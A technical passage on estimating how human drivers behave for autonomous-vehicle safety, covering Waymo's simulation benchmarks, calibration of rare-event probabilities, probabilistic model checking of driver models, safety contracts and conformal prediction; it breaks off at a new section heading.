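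Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark scores simulated traffic. A model generates 32 futures for every road user in the scene, including the ego vehicle. The scoring software compares them with the recording on ten features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a car runs a red light. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the values in the 32 futures and uses it to estimate the likelihood of the recorded value. If a car's speed falls in the same band as the recorded speed in 24 of the 32 futures, the likelihood is about 0.75. The overall realism score weights motion at 20 per cent, interactions at 45 per cent and the map at 35 per cent, according to *TerraZero* (2026).

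On the 2025 version of this benchmark, a model in which every road user keeps a constant velocity scores 0.3985, and SMART-R1 (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025) scores 0.7855. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists both scores and gives 0.8330 for the recorded future itself, so little room for improvement remains.

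The table compares recent results with those of older or simpler models. The DONUT-NLL figures come from Knoche and colleagues, and the other motion and interaction figures come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Benchmark and score | Older or simpler model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, soft mAP | 0.474 (ModeSeq, 2024) | 0.502 (DONUT-NLL, 2026) |
| Motion, miss rate | 12.0% (ModeSeq, 2024) | 9.0% (DONUT-NLL, 2026) |
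| Interaction, soft mAP | 0.069 (Waymo's baseline) | 0.298 (Parallel ModeSeq, 2025) |
| Interaction, miss rate | 77.5% (Waymo's baseline) | 37.8% (Parallel ModeSeq, 2025) |
| Sim Agents, realism | 0.399 (constant velocity) | 0.786 (SMART-R1, 2025) |

The leaderboards remain open, although Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competitions for 2026. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) report a slightly higher realism score of 0.7867. However, they gave every model they compared full marks for obeying traffic lights, because earlier versions of the benchmark hadn't measured this. They also warn that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate.

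A simulator can score higher on this measure of realism and still have more crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a network that imitated 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts abnormal events separately and includes every moving road user, while Waymo scores only some of them.

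### Telling 0.1 per cent from 0.3 per cent

The leaderboards hardly test whether a predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Waymo uses only the order of the confidence scores and doesn't require them to add up to 1, so halving every score wouldn't change a model's soft mAP. Zhou and colleagues use soft mAP to judge calibration, but it can't show whether predictions given a confidence of 0.1 per cent come true one time in a thousand.

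Suppose a model gives a 0.1 per cent probability that a driver will run a red light, but the true rate is 0.3 per cent. If nothing is known about what happens after a violation, people's contribution to the shortfall in the safety bound is three times what the model implies. To check the model, an analyst has to collect scenes in which it gave about 0.1 per cent and count the violations. In 1,000 independent scenes, the analyst would expect one violation if the model is right and three if the rate is 0.3 per cent. Seeing exactly two would do little to distinguish the two rates, because the chance of that is 18 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher one.

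At violation rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the expected counts in 5,300 scenes are 5.3 and 15.9. If the analyst accepts the model at nine violations or fewer and rejects it at ten or more, the chance of a wrong decision is just under 5 per cent at either rate. Telling 0.01 per cent from 0.03 per cent takes ten times as many scenes, about 53,000. The whole Waymo test set has about 45,000 scenes, and only some of them show a driver approaching a red light.

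Waymo also chooses which road users to predict partly for their interesting behaviour, so violation rates among them may not match those on the road. A model that is calibrated overall can also be badly wrong about a particular group. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers run the red light 0.05 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent, who are driving home late at night, run it 1.05 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 0.1 per cent for every driver is calibrated on average, but its prediction for the late-night drivers is less than a tenth of their true rate.

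Many models assign poor probabilities even to common manoeuvres. In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied models that propose 64 modes and then reduce them to five, and found that winner-take-all training tends to split one manoeuvre among many modes. Suppose a driver has a 60 per cent chance of turning right and a 40 per cent chance of going straight on. If the model spreads the right turn over twelve modes at 5 per cent each and the straight path over four modes at 10 per cent each, a planner that keeps the four most probable modes will prepare only for the straight path.

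In tests on the nuScenes dataset, Wu and colleagues kept the five most probable paths predicted by the Wayformer model. The closest path was off by an average of 8.3 metres at the final moment. When they merged neighbouring paths instead, the error was about 3 metres. On the same dataset, they also retrained only the probabilities assigned to the paths. This reduced the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, by 59 per cent for Wayformer and 32 per cent for another model. On Waymo's data, the retraining reduced errors much less, and Wayformer's miss rate rose.

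Knoche and colleagues found a different fault in a model called QCNet, which represented uncertainty relative to the direction a car was last heading. This works badly on a bend. They picked the endpoints that would minimise distance error if QCNet's probabilities were right, but in one version the error rose from 1.3 to 3.0 metres. The test is useful because it turns an ordinary benchmark into a check on the predicted distribution.

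Average scores are still uninformative about rare violations. If 1 driver in 1,000 runs the red light and a model that always predicts a stop is 40 metres out each time, the violations add only 0.04 metres to its average final error. The model could offset that by being 4 per cent more accurate about everyone else. Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually leave the violation out of its six paths, because another guess about where the driver will stop is more likely to reduce its error. Likelihood is a better measure, but if the true rate were 0.3 per cent, correcting a predicted probability of 0.1 per cent would improve the average log-likelihood by only about 0.0013 per scene. The average penalties in the nuScenes experiments were in the hundreds or thousands.

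The realism score has a similar problem. With 32 simulated futures per scene, a simulator that gives an event a probability of 0.1 per cent produces it at least once in about 3 per cent of scenes, and a simulator that gives it 0.3 per cent does so in about 9 per cent. In scenes where neither produces the event, the two simulators look the same on this feature.

A model's accuracy also varies with the type of road user, which an average does not show. Parallel ModeSeq missed 28 per cent of the interactions between vehicles but 49 per cent of those involving a cyclist.

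### What the driver would have done otherwise

To choose between turning and waiting, a planner needs a prediction of what the oncoming driver would do in each case, but a recording shows only what the driver did after the choice the vehicle actually made.

Suppose a test vehicle with a person at the wheel meets 100 oncoming drivers at left turns. Fifty of them wave it through, and 49 of these slow down when it turns. The other fifty don't wave, so it waits. If the recorded tracks leave out the waving, a network trained on them will learn that drivers slow down 98 per cent of the time when the vehicle turns. If an autonomous vehicle relied on this figure and turned in front of all 100, the true figure could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if none of the drivers who didn't wave slowed down, to 99 per cent, if all of them did. The recordings can't narrow this range, because the test vehicle never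 turned in front of those drivers.

Recordings can show how drivers would respond if the vehicle acted differently, provided they include everything that influenced both the vehicle's choice and the driver's response, or the vehicle chose partly at random. Neither condition is common, and random choices can be dangerous, such as turning in front of traffic. Sadigh and colleagues got more direct evidence by having a car nudge drivers and measuring their responses, but they tested only eight people, in a simulator. A model of what drivers want, such as the noisily rational model, can also predict their responses, but only by assuming that they have the same goals and make the same errors in the new situation.

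Replaying a recording doesn't help either, because, as Waymo points out, recorded road users can't respond when the ego vehicle changes its behaviour. If new software brakes where the original vehicle didn't, the recorded car behind will drive through the ego vehicle. Waymo therefore requires simulated road users to respond to what the ego vehicle has already done, without access to its plans, so that the same simulator could in principle test new software. But the score compares the simulation with only one recorded future, so two simulators could get the same score and predict completely different outcomes if the ego vehicle had turned.

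*ECoSim* (2026) tests counterfactual and rare traffic by giving road users the behaviour of others in similar situations. This can show that a simulator can produce such behaviour, but not how often people would behave that way. Lu and colleagues let engineers adjust how strongly each simulated road user favours safety or low speed. An early version achieved low speeds by making 76 per cent of the adjusted road users stall, though people in less of a hurry seldom drive that way.

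### Rules, networks and mixtures of the two

Rule-based models give a direct answer to what-if questions. The widely used Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration of a following car to

a = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s/d)²],

where A is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, d the gap to the car ahead and s the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. Suppose a driver is following 30 metres behind the ego vehicle at 20 metres per second, with standard motorway settings. If the ego vehicle is also travelling at 20, the driver wants a gap of 22 metres and accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15, the wanted gap is 42 metres and the driver brakes at 3.6.

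The formula gives this answer even if no recorded driver was ever in that position, but it gives the same answer for a driver who is looking at a phone. Its designers built the model to avoid collisions, so the simulated driver behind always avoids a crash, and an engineer can't use the model to find out whether real drivers would.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) keeps the formula but learns each driver's desired speed and the random variation in the driver's acceleration. The software tries many settings, simulates each a moment ahead, keeps those that place the simulated car near the real one, and repeats. The paper compares this hybrid with five other models on 15 scenes from US Highway 101 and 15 from German highways, each with 20 vehicles. The table gives the position error after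 five seconds and the number of collisions.

| Model | Error, US | Error, Germany | Collisions, US | Collisions, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, default settings | 27.8 m | 18.3 m | 0 | 0 |
| Rules, one fitted set | 7.3 m | 35.1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid, fitted to each driver | 5.9 m | 8.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 10.4 m | 13.6 m | 53 | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m | 113 | 0 |
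| Constant acceleration | 12.6 m | 11.0 m | 119 | 27 |

The hybrid was the most accurate on the American highway. On the German highways, where traffic flowed freely, assuming constant speed worked much better than any of the driver models. In a separate test, 21 people watched videos of merging traffic and could tell the hybrid's driving from real driving only about 56 per cent of the time. The neural network is several years older than those on the current leaderboards, so its collision counts may not apply to them.

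A model fitted in one place can predict poorly in another. The single fitted set of rules had a desired speed of 17.8 metres per second, about 40 miles per hour, which is slow for a German highway and probably explains much of the 35-metre error. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses Waymo's realism measure, which compares a model's driving with recorded human driving. Even if engineers can train a model without recordings from a new city, they need some to check its realism there.

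Learned simulators generally score higher for realism than rule-based ones. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives the rule-based simulator SUMO 0.653 on the 2024 version of the realism measure. Agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves have had to react to many unusual manoeuvres, but nothing guarantees that they react as people would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, such agents scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 with a little.

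Making the rules more human can also bring back collisions. In *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior*, Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer (2022) learned settings for following and changing lanes from recorded traffic. The average error over five seconds fell from 4.2 metres with the default rules to 1.6 metres, but the frequency of collisions rose from zero to 0.0032, which they attribute to the model's randomness. Drivers in the American in-car recordings crashed about once in 39,000 miles, so the simulated crashes, on a short stretch of highway, are almost certainly too frequent. They also have the wrong cause, since the model draws a new random error in acceleration at every step and these errors partly cancel out. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds, by contrast, can miss a braking car for that whole time.

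## Formal checking of driver models learned from data

A simulator estimates how often a driver leaves the road by running many simulated drives and counting the departures, but a few thousand runs may miss a rare event altogether. Model checking avoids this sampling error by computing the probability of an event over every path through a model. The answer is exact for that model, but whether it applies to a real driver depends on how engineers built the model from driving data.

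### An hour of driving as a Markov chain

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, built a probabilistic model of driver behavior at Berkeley from data on people driving in a simulator. Several people drove four courses, producing more than an hour of training data. A phone app prompted them to answer calls or text messages while they drove. A Microsoft Kinect, a depth-sensing camera, tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the simulator recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

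The software described each moment by the road over the next four seconds (its edges and curves, any obstacles, the car's distance from the lane centre) and by the driver's pose over the previous two seconds. It grouped similar moments into 50 clusters by road, then split each into three by pose, making 150 clusters. For each cluster, it used the steering recorded over the next 1.2 seconds as the prediction. A simplified model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour converted this steering into a set of possible paths, each about 32 metres long.

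An hour of data is not much for 150 clusters. It contains 3,000 separate stretches of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 per cluster. Starting a new stretch every 30 milliseconds would give many more, but neighbouring ones would be nearly identical. If a driver stays on the road in 20 independent stretches, the chance of leaving it could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Sadigh and colleagues calculated each cluster's transition probabilities from where its paths ended. Suppose 100 paths start in the centre of the right lane, and 90 end in that lane, 8 in the left lane and 2 off the road. The cluster becomes a state in a Markov chain, and the next state is "right lane" with probability 0.90, "left lane" with probability 0.08 and "unsafe" with probability 0.02. They joined such states along a road with a straight stretch, a right turn, a left turn and another straight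 stretch. One version had an obstacle just before the right turn.

Because 100 paths give only rough estimates of these probabilities, Sadigh and colleagues used a convex Markov chain. Each state has a set of probability distributions for the next state, instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. At each step, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is then drawn at random from it.

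The model has separate states for attentive and distracted driving. The researchers labelled a driver attentive if the pose suggested both hands on the wheel, and distracted if it suggested holding a phone or texting. A driver lost in thought with both hands on the wheel therefore counts as attentive.

### Worst-case probabilities

Engineers write their questions about the model in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Sadigh and colleagues' main question was

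P_max [Distracted U Unsafe],

where U means "until". This is the highest probability, over all the adversary's choices, that the driver stays distracted until the car leaves the road. P_min is the lowest. Engineers can also write a requirement, such as P≤0.01 [Distracted U Unsafe], which the model satisfies only if the highest probability is at most 1 per cent. Other operators refer to the next step, or to everything within k steps.

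One way to compute the worst case is to work backwards from the end of the road. Suppose the driver in the example has a second stretch to cover after the first, with a 2 per cent chance of leaving the road from the right lane and a 10 per cent chance from the left. With exact probabilities, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.10, or 4.6 per cent. Now suppose the adversary may change each probability by up to 5 per cent of its value. In the second stretch, it raises the two risks to 2.1 and 10.5 per cent. In the first, it raises the chance of leaving the road to 0.021 and, because the left lane is more dangerous, the chance of moving left to 0.084. This lowers the chance of staying in the right lane to 0.895. The total risk becomes 4.9 per cent, the highest value these limits allow.

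The study's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so larger road models remain practical. For three drivers, it computed the highest and lowest probabilities of leaving the road, finishing without swerving, finishing without leaving the right lane, and finishing without braking. The calculations covered attentive and distracted driving, with and without the obstacle.

All three drivers were more likely to leave the road when there was an obstacle. They were also more likely to do so when distracted, though how much more likely varied by driver. The second driver often ended up in the left lane, while the other two mostly kept right. The first two braked often and the third rarely.

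These results are plausible, and they support fitting a separate model to each driver. A sample of three people is too small to show how much a phone raises the risk for drivers in general. The drivers also had to stay either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre. Sadigh and colleagues left changes of attention for future work, so the model does not cover a driver who checks a phone on the straight and looks up at the bend.

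### How wide the uncertainty sets are

The worst case is only as bad as the uncertainty sets allow, and the sets in this study are too narrow for a safety bound. Sadigh and colleagues used two kinds. The simpler is an interval around each observed share p,

[CL × p, (2 − CL) × p],

where CL is a "confidence level" between 0 and 1. If 2 of 100 paths leave the road, p is 0.02, and a confidence level of 95 per cent gives an interval from 0.019 to 0.021.

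This formula ignores the sample size. It gives the same interval for 2 exits in 100 paths as for 2,000 in 100,000, although the larger sample is much stronger evidence. The usual one-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson limit is about 0.062 for 2 in 100 and 0.0207 for 2,000 in 100,000. For the small sample, the upper end of the study's interval is about a third of what it should be. Over two stretches of road with this risk, the chance of leaving the road is about 4 per cent using the interval's upper value and 12 per cent using the Clopper–Pearson limit.

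No confidence level would fix this, because even at a level of zero the upper end of the interval is only twice the observed share, or 0.04. The interval's width is also proportional to p, so the rarest behaviour gets the narrowest interval, even though the data contain the least information about it. If none of the 100 paths leaves the road, the interval runs from zero to zero, and leaving the road is impossible in the model. By the rule of three, the probability could be as high as about 3 per cent.

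The second kind of set keeps every distribution f that explains the data well enough. If h(s′) is the number of recorded moves to state s′, the set contains every f for which

Σ h(s′) log f(s′) ≥ β.

The left side is the log-likelihood of the data. It reaches its maximum, β_max, when f equals the observed shares, and a lower β admits more distributions. This set narrows as the sample grows, and it allows some probability for a move that nobody made in the recordings. It is the better choice, and Sadigh and colleagues used it for their main results.

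The problem is how they chose β. The paper gives

CL = 1 − F(2(β_max − β)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In standard statistical theory, F(2(β_max − β)) is roughly the probability that the set contains the true distribution when the sample is large. The formula as printed therefore has the confidence level backwards. A "95 per cent" set should contain the driver's true probabilities only about 5 per cent of the time.

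The paper also uses three degrees of freedom instead of two, although three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two free values. Correcting this raises the coverage of the "95 per cent" set to about 16 per cent. The table uses three degrees of freedom, as the paper does, and applies the formula to the example with 2 exits in 100 paths.

| Confidence level as printed | Approximate coverage | Highest chance of leaving the road |
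|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.045 |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.029 |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.025 |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 0.086 |

The last row is higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.062 mainly because it covers all three probabilities at once.

The study's results fit this reading. The probability of reaching an unsafe state fell as the confidence level rose from 60 to 99 per cent, whereas with ordinary confidence sets the worst case gets worse as confidence rises. Sadigh and colleagues seem to have meant confidence in the measurements, so that an engineer who trusts the observed shares more uses a smaller set. This is a reasonable parameter to have, but it doesn't measure statistical coverage, so a worst case computed at "95 per cent" is not a bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

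The finding that attentive driving is safer than distracted driving is more robust than the individual probabilities, because it held at every coverage level the researchers tried. But their widest sets had about 40 per cent coverage, so the results don't show whether the difference would remain with conventional 95 per cent sets.

### Proofs about the model and facts about the driver

If an engineer corrects the formula and the checker returns a worst case of 1 per cent, this proves that the modelled driver leaves the road at most 1 per cent of the time for any probabilities in the sets. To apply this bound to a person, the engineer needs evidence that the person's true probabilities lie in the sets and that the model's structure is right.

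In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. If a driver nearly leaves the road and returns to the right lane, the chain predicts the same behaviour as for a driver who never drifted. But the first driver may be more careful after the scare, or may be drowsy and drift again. Engineers can add states that record recent mistakes, but this leaves less data for each state. People may also drive differently in a simulator, where leaving the road can't injure them.

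The safety contract requires a lane-departure rate across all the drivers the ego vehicle meets. Suppose the checker gives worst-case rates of 1 per cent for attentive drivers and 5 per cent for distracted ones, and 6.4 per cent of drivers are holding a phone, as in the American in-car recordings. The combined rate is 0.936 × 1 + 0.064 × 5, or about 1.3 per cent. If leaving the lane breaks the assumption, P(A) is at least 98.7 per cent, provided the worst-case rates hold across the population and the rate of phone use matches that on the road in question. Active probing could refine this figure for one oncoming driver.

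Engineers can also base a driver model on a theory of how people think. In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) pointed out that the Berkeley study did not explicitly model the driver's thinking. They used ACT-R, a framework for computer models of human memory, perception and movement. Their simulated driver repeatedly adjusts the steering and speed, checks the surrounding traffic and decides whether to change lanes.

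In this model, a driver in the right lane who is t seconds behind the car ahead moves left with probability e^(−αt), subject to random errors in judging distance. With α at 0.5, a driver two seconds behind changes lanes 37 per cent of the time, and one four seconds behind does so 14 per cent of the time. Eiras and colleagues turned the model into an ordinary Markov chain and checked it against requirements written in PCTL. A typical requirement is that the probability of ever coming too close to the nearest car is below 0.001. They also designed an assistance system that suggests actions to the driver or makes small corrections itself, choosing whatever is most likely to meet the requirement.

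Such a model can give answers for situations that no recording contains, but its probabilities come from an assumed equation, without uncertainty sets. If the true α is 0.4, the driver two seconds behind changes lanes 45 per cent of the time, not 37 per cent. A model checker will compute an exact answer with either value. Eiras and colleagues also assume that the other car's motion is predictable, which they accept is unrealistic on a large scale. A requirement of 0.001 is demanding for a model with these assumptions, and showing that it is accurate to that level would require tests against recorded drivers.

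### A target probability at stop signs

Researchers in Domitilla Del Vecchio's group at MIT compared a guaranteed probability of safety with recorded driving. *Design of Driver-Assist Systems Under Probabilistic Safety Specifications Near Stop Signs* (2015), by McNew, who worked at a Toyota technical centre, Forghani Oozroody and colleagues, describes a system that brakes for the driver when the car ahead is likely to slow down. The designer chooses a target probability, such as 0.9, and the system intervenes as late as it can while keeping the probability of safety at or above that target.

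A late intervention is useful because drivers may regard early braking as a false alarm. But a heavy vehicle that follows closely and brakes weakly may have to start braking before the car ahead does, so its software must predict what the driver ahead will do.

The model gives the acceleration of the car ahead as

acceleration = ax + bv + d,

where x is its position relative to the stop sign and v its speed. The researchers estimated a and b from data. The term d varies from one approach to another and follows a normal distribution. It covers differences between drivers as well as the same driver's variation from day to day.

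Braking harder leaves either car further back at every later moment, so the software needs to simulate only one future. For a target of 0.9, it sets d to the value that only the hardest-braking 10 per cent of approaches go beyond. It then simulates the car ahead behaving this way while the following car brakes as hard as it can. If they come too close, the system has to brake now. If they don't, the following car is also safe against the gentler 90 per cent, and the driver keeps control.

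The researchers fitted the model to 125 approaches by one middle-aged man on an 11-kilometre route in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 30 places such as stop signs, speed bumps and roundabouts. They also used radar to record 41 other drivers on the same route, one approach each, without the drivers' knowledge. The following car was simulated. In each trial it started at a random speed and distance and kept accelerating until the system intervened, while the car ahead repeated a recorded approach. The researchers ran 5,000 trials for each setting.

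They also tested a version that warns the driver instead of braking. To model the driver's response, they recorded the same man's reactions to 104 warnings on a display. The software splits the target between the two people. If it allows enough time for 91 per cent of the driver's responses, it must be safe against 0.8/0.91, or about 88 per cent, of the approaches by the car ahead to reach an overall target of 0.8. The table shows the share of trials that stayed safe, with the warning version set to allow for 91 per cent of responses.

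| Target | Automatic braking, the man's own approaches | Automatic braking, 41 other drivers | Warning, 41 other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| 0.8 | 0.822 | 0.832 | 0.860 |
| 0.9 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

For the man's own approaches, the researchers always tested the model on a fifth of the data they had not used to fit it. With automatic braking, the results were close to the targets, though slightly below the lowest one. With warnings, the share of safe trials exceeded the target at every setting they tried. McNew and colleagues attribute this mainly to the driver slowing more than the model predicted, because he usually eased off the accelerator near a junction before braking.

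The model of one man predicted 41 strangers encouragingly well. However, the 5,000 trials reused each stranger's approach about 120 times, so they provide evidence about only 41 people. Even if the system had been safe behind all 41, the data would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent. The targets of 0.7 to 0.9 also test the middle of the normal distribution, where most of the data lie. A target of 0.9999 would depend on behaviour 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, and 125 approaches are too few to check this.

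Failure rates would be much lower in ordinary driving, because every simulated follower accelerated towards a slowing car until the system stopped it, which few people do. But the model leaves out other dangers. It keeps d constant during an approach, so it can't represent a driver who brakes gently and then brakes hard when a child runs out. The calculation for warnings also assumes that the follower's response time is independent of how hard the car ahead brakes. The researchers don't report measuring those response times in drivers distracted by a phone.

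McNew and colleagues also compared their method with one that guards against the most extreme behaviour in the 125 approaches. In a simulated example, the other method intervened earliest, followed by theirs with a target of 0.98 and then theirs with a target of 0.8.

### Contracts built from counterexamples

When several cars can turn or change lanes, checking one extreme future is no longer enough to cover all the others. In *Counterexample-Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving*, DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018) build the contract with software that alternates between looking for a collision and changing the contract to prevent it.

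The first step, called falsification, uses gradients to adjust the paths of the other cars towards a collision. If the search succeeds, it produces a counterexample, a specific traffic behaviour that makes the current contract unsafe. The software then treats the counterexample as an obstacle and computes a reachable set, the range of things the ego vehicle can do while avoiding that obstacle. It derives the new contract from this set and starts the search again.

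In the unprotected left turn, the contract might at first allow the ego vehicle to turn whenever the oncoming car is at least 65 metres away. The search finds that an oncoming driver who accelerates at 2 metres per second squared covers 76 metres in the four seconds the turn takes and hits the ego vehicle. The software then shrinks the allowed set so that the ego vehicle must wait for a larger gap or clear the lane sooner. The next search might find a second car that pulls out from behind the first.

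Chen and colleagues' method for learning bounds from recordings also uses counterexamples, but it changes the assumption about other drivers and keeps the controller the same, whereas DeCastro and colleagues change what the ego vehicle may do. DeCastro describes the resulting contract as a sufficient condition at the controller's interface. Checking a controller against this condition is far easier than verifying the whole decision system, a task he considers computationally intractable.

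They tested the method in simulated traffic with several interacting cars, and the contracts separated safe from unsafe behaviour. They also used it to examine how relaxing traffic rules affects safety. This could be useful when a lorry blocks the lane and the ego vehicle has to cross a solid line to get past.

*Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving* (Liebenwein, 2018) extended the approach to large road networks. It divided a network into pieces, such as a junction or a stretch of road, and gave each a contract with its neighbours. The guarantee for one piece, perhaps a maximum speed on leaving it, can serve as an assumption for the next. This kept the calculation manageable in experiments that included the Manhattan road network.

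The contracts guarantee safety with respect to probabilistic models of traffic behaviour. If a model underestimates how likely drivers are to run red lights, the contract will be too permissive around those who do. The gradient-based search can also get stuck at a near miss when a different manoeuvre would have caused a crash, so failing to find a crash is weaker evidence of safety than proving that none is possible.

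### Combining tests, proofs and outside assumptions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contract-based methods can't quantify a system's safety when its components don't meet their contracts, for example because a camera's neural network sometimes misjudges distances. ScenicProver, the tool from Vin and colleagues that can combine a proof for some conditions with tests for the rest, partly addresses this objection by giving every contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds, along with the confidence in that bound.

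Engineers can get these numbers in three ways. They can run simulations and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula. They can write a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks each step, and a checked proof gives a probability of 1. Or they can enter an outside figure, such as one from a manufacturer's specification, which the tool uses without checking.

The tool combines two contracts that must both hold by adding their failure probabilities. In the emergency-braking example, the distance estimate is accurate with probability at least 0.9559, based on eight hours of simulation, the sensor makers' guarantees and a proof about the median of three readings. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 0.99. The distance estimate and the brakes may therefore fail with probabilities of up to 0.0441 and 0.01, so the whole system satisfies its contract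 with probability at least 0.9459. The bounds for the distance estimate and the brakes each have a confidence of 99.9 per cent, which gives 99.8 per cent for both together.

Testing the perception system without the makers' guarantees gave a bound of 0.9155 for the same computing time. The combined method had already reached a higher bound, 0.9327, after 15 minutes. About 35 per cent of the simulated conditions needed no testing.

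The result still depends on the driver ahead. The contract guarantees that the ego vehicle stays more than 5 metres behind, but it assumes that the car ahead keeps below a certain speed and loses no more than 0.9 units of speed per time step, which is exactly how much the ego vehicle loses when it brakes fully. The figure of 0.9459 is a bound on "G or not A" (the guarantee holds or the assumption fails), so a collision counts as a success if the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed.

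An engineer can correct for this by subtracting the probability that the driver breaks the assumption:

P(G) ≥ P(G or not A) − P(not A).

If 2 per cent of drivers brake too hard, the bound falls to 0.926. If the engineer knows only that 2 drivers in a sample of 100 did so, the upper limit on the rate is 0.062, the bound falls to 0.884, and the overall confidence drops to about 95 per cent.

ScenicProver can record an estimate like this as an outside assumption. It prints an assurance case, a tree that lists every test, proof and assumption behind the final number. A regulator could therefore see that the result depends on 100 observed drivers. The tool would not check whether those drivers were representative, or whether someone had used an interval that ends at 0.021.

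## Guarantees calibrated on a finite sample of behaviour

A model checker's result applies to a real driver only if the model has the right structure, which is hard to verify. Conformal prediction instead measures how wrong past forecasts have been and leaves room for errors of that size. It works with any forecast, good or bad, and doesn't need a correct model of how people drive. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the method in a 2005 book.

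### From past errors to a safety margin

In the earlier left-turn example, an oncoming car is 75 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, and the ego vehicle's software forecasts that it will keep its speed. To calibrate this forecast, engineers collect N earlier encounters that they didn't use to build it. They score each encounter by the largest distance between the car's forecast and actual positions over the next four seconds. A driver who kept a steady speed scores zero, and one who accelerated at 1 metre per second squared scores 8 metres.

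The engineers choose α, the chance of error they will accept, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The radius is score number

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99, so the radius is the 990th score. The software draws a tube of that radius around the forecast, and the planner stays out of it. If the 990th score is 9 metres, the oncoming car could cover up to 69 metres in four seconds, and the ego vehicle can turn. If it is 16 metres, the car could cover 76, and the ego vehicle has to wait.

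The tube contains the new driver's whole path with a probability of at least 99 per cent, provided that the 999 old encounters and the new one are exchangeable. Encounters are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability, as is the case when they are independent and come from the same distribution. If no scores are tied, the new driver's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th. It falls within the radius if it is among the lowest 990, which has a probability of 990/1,000. This argument does not depend on how people drive, so the guarantee still holds when the forecast is poor, although the scores are then large and the tube is wide.

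In the safety contract, the assumption A is that the driver stays inside the tube. Here engineers choose the probability first and then use the data to determine the tube, so that P(A) is at least 1 − α. Usually they choose the assumption first and then try to find out how often people keep to it. If the planner always stays clear of the tube, P(safe) is also at least 1 − α.

The tube may be too wide to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates a forecast of constant speed and heading on vehicles from the nuScenes recordings. The tube's radius for 90 per cent coverage grows from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds, which is wider than most roads.

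The number of encounters, N, also limits how small α can be. If α is below 1/(N + 1), k is larger than N, so there is no kth score and the method sets the radius to infinity. With 999 encounters, the radius is finite only if α is at least 1 in 1,000. For α = one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 encounters, and with exactly that many the radius is the largest score. A single tracking error, or one driver who made a U-turn, could then determine the width of the tube for every driver.

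### Luck in the calibration sample

The 99 per cent is an average over calibration samples as well as over drivers, but engineers have only one sample. With N = 999 and α = 0.01, about 46 per cent of samples would produce a tube that covers less than 99 per cent of future drivers, though rarely less than 98 per cent. Similarly, in the nuScenes experiment, the standard method met its 90 per cent target on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, but in only 55.4 per cent of the individual splits.

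Engineers can use a higher-ranked score to be confident that the guarantee holds for the sample they have. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses an exact formula based on the beta distribution to choose that score. By this formula, if the radius is the largest score, 459 encounters are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that the tube misses at most 1 per cent of drivers. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, since 0.99 to the power of 459 is just under 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that the tube misses at most one driver in a million takes about 4.6 million encounters.

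### When people react to the vehicle

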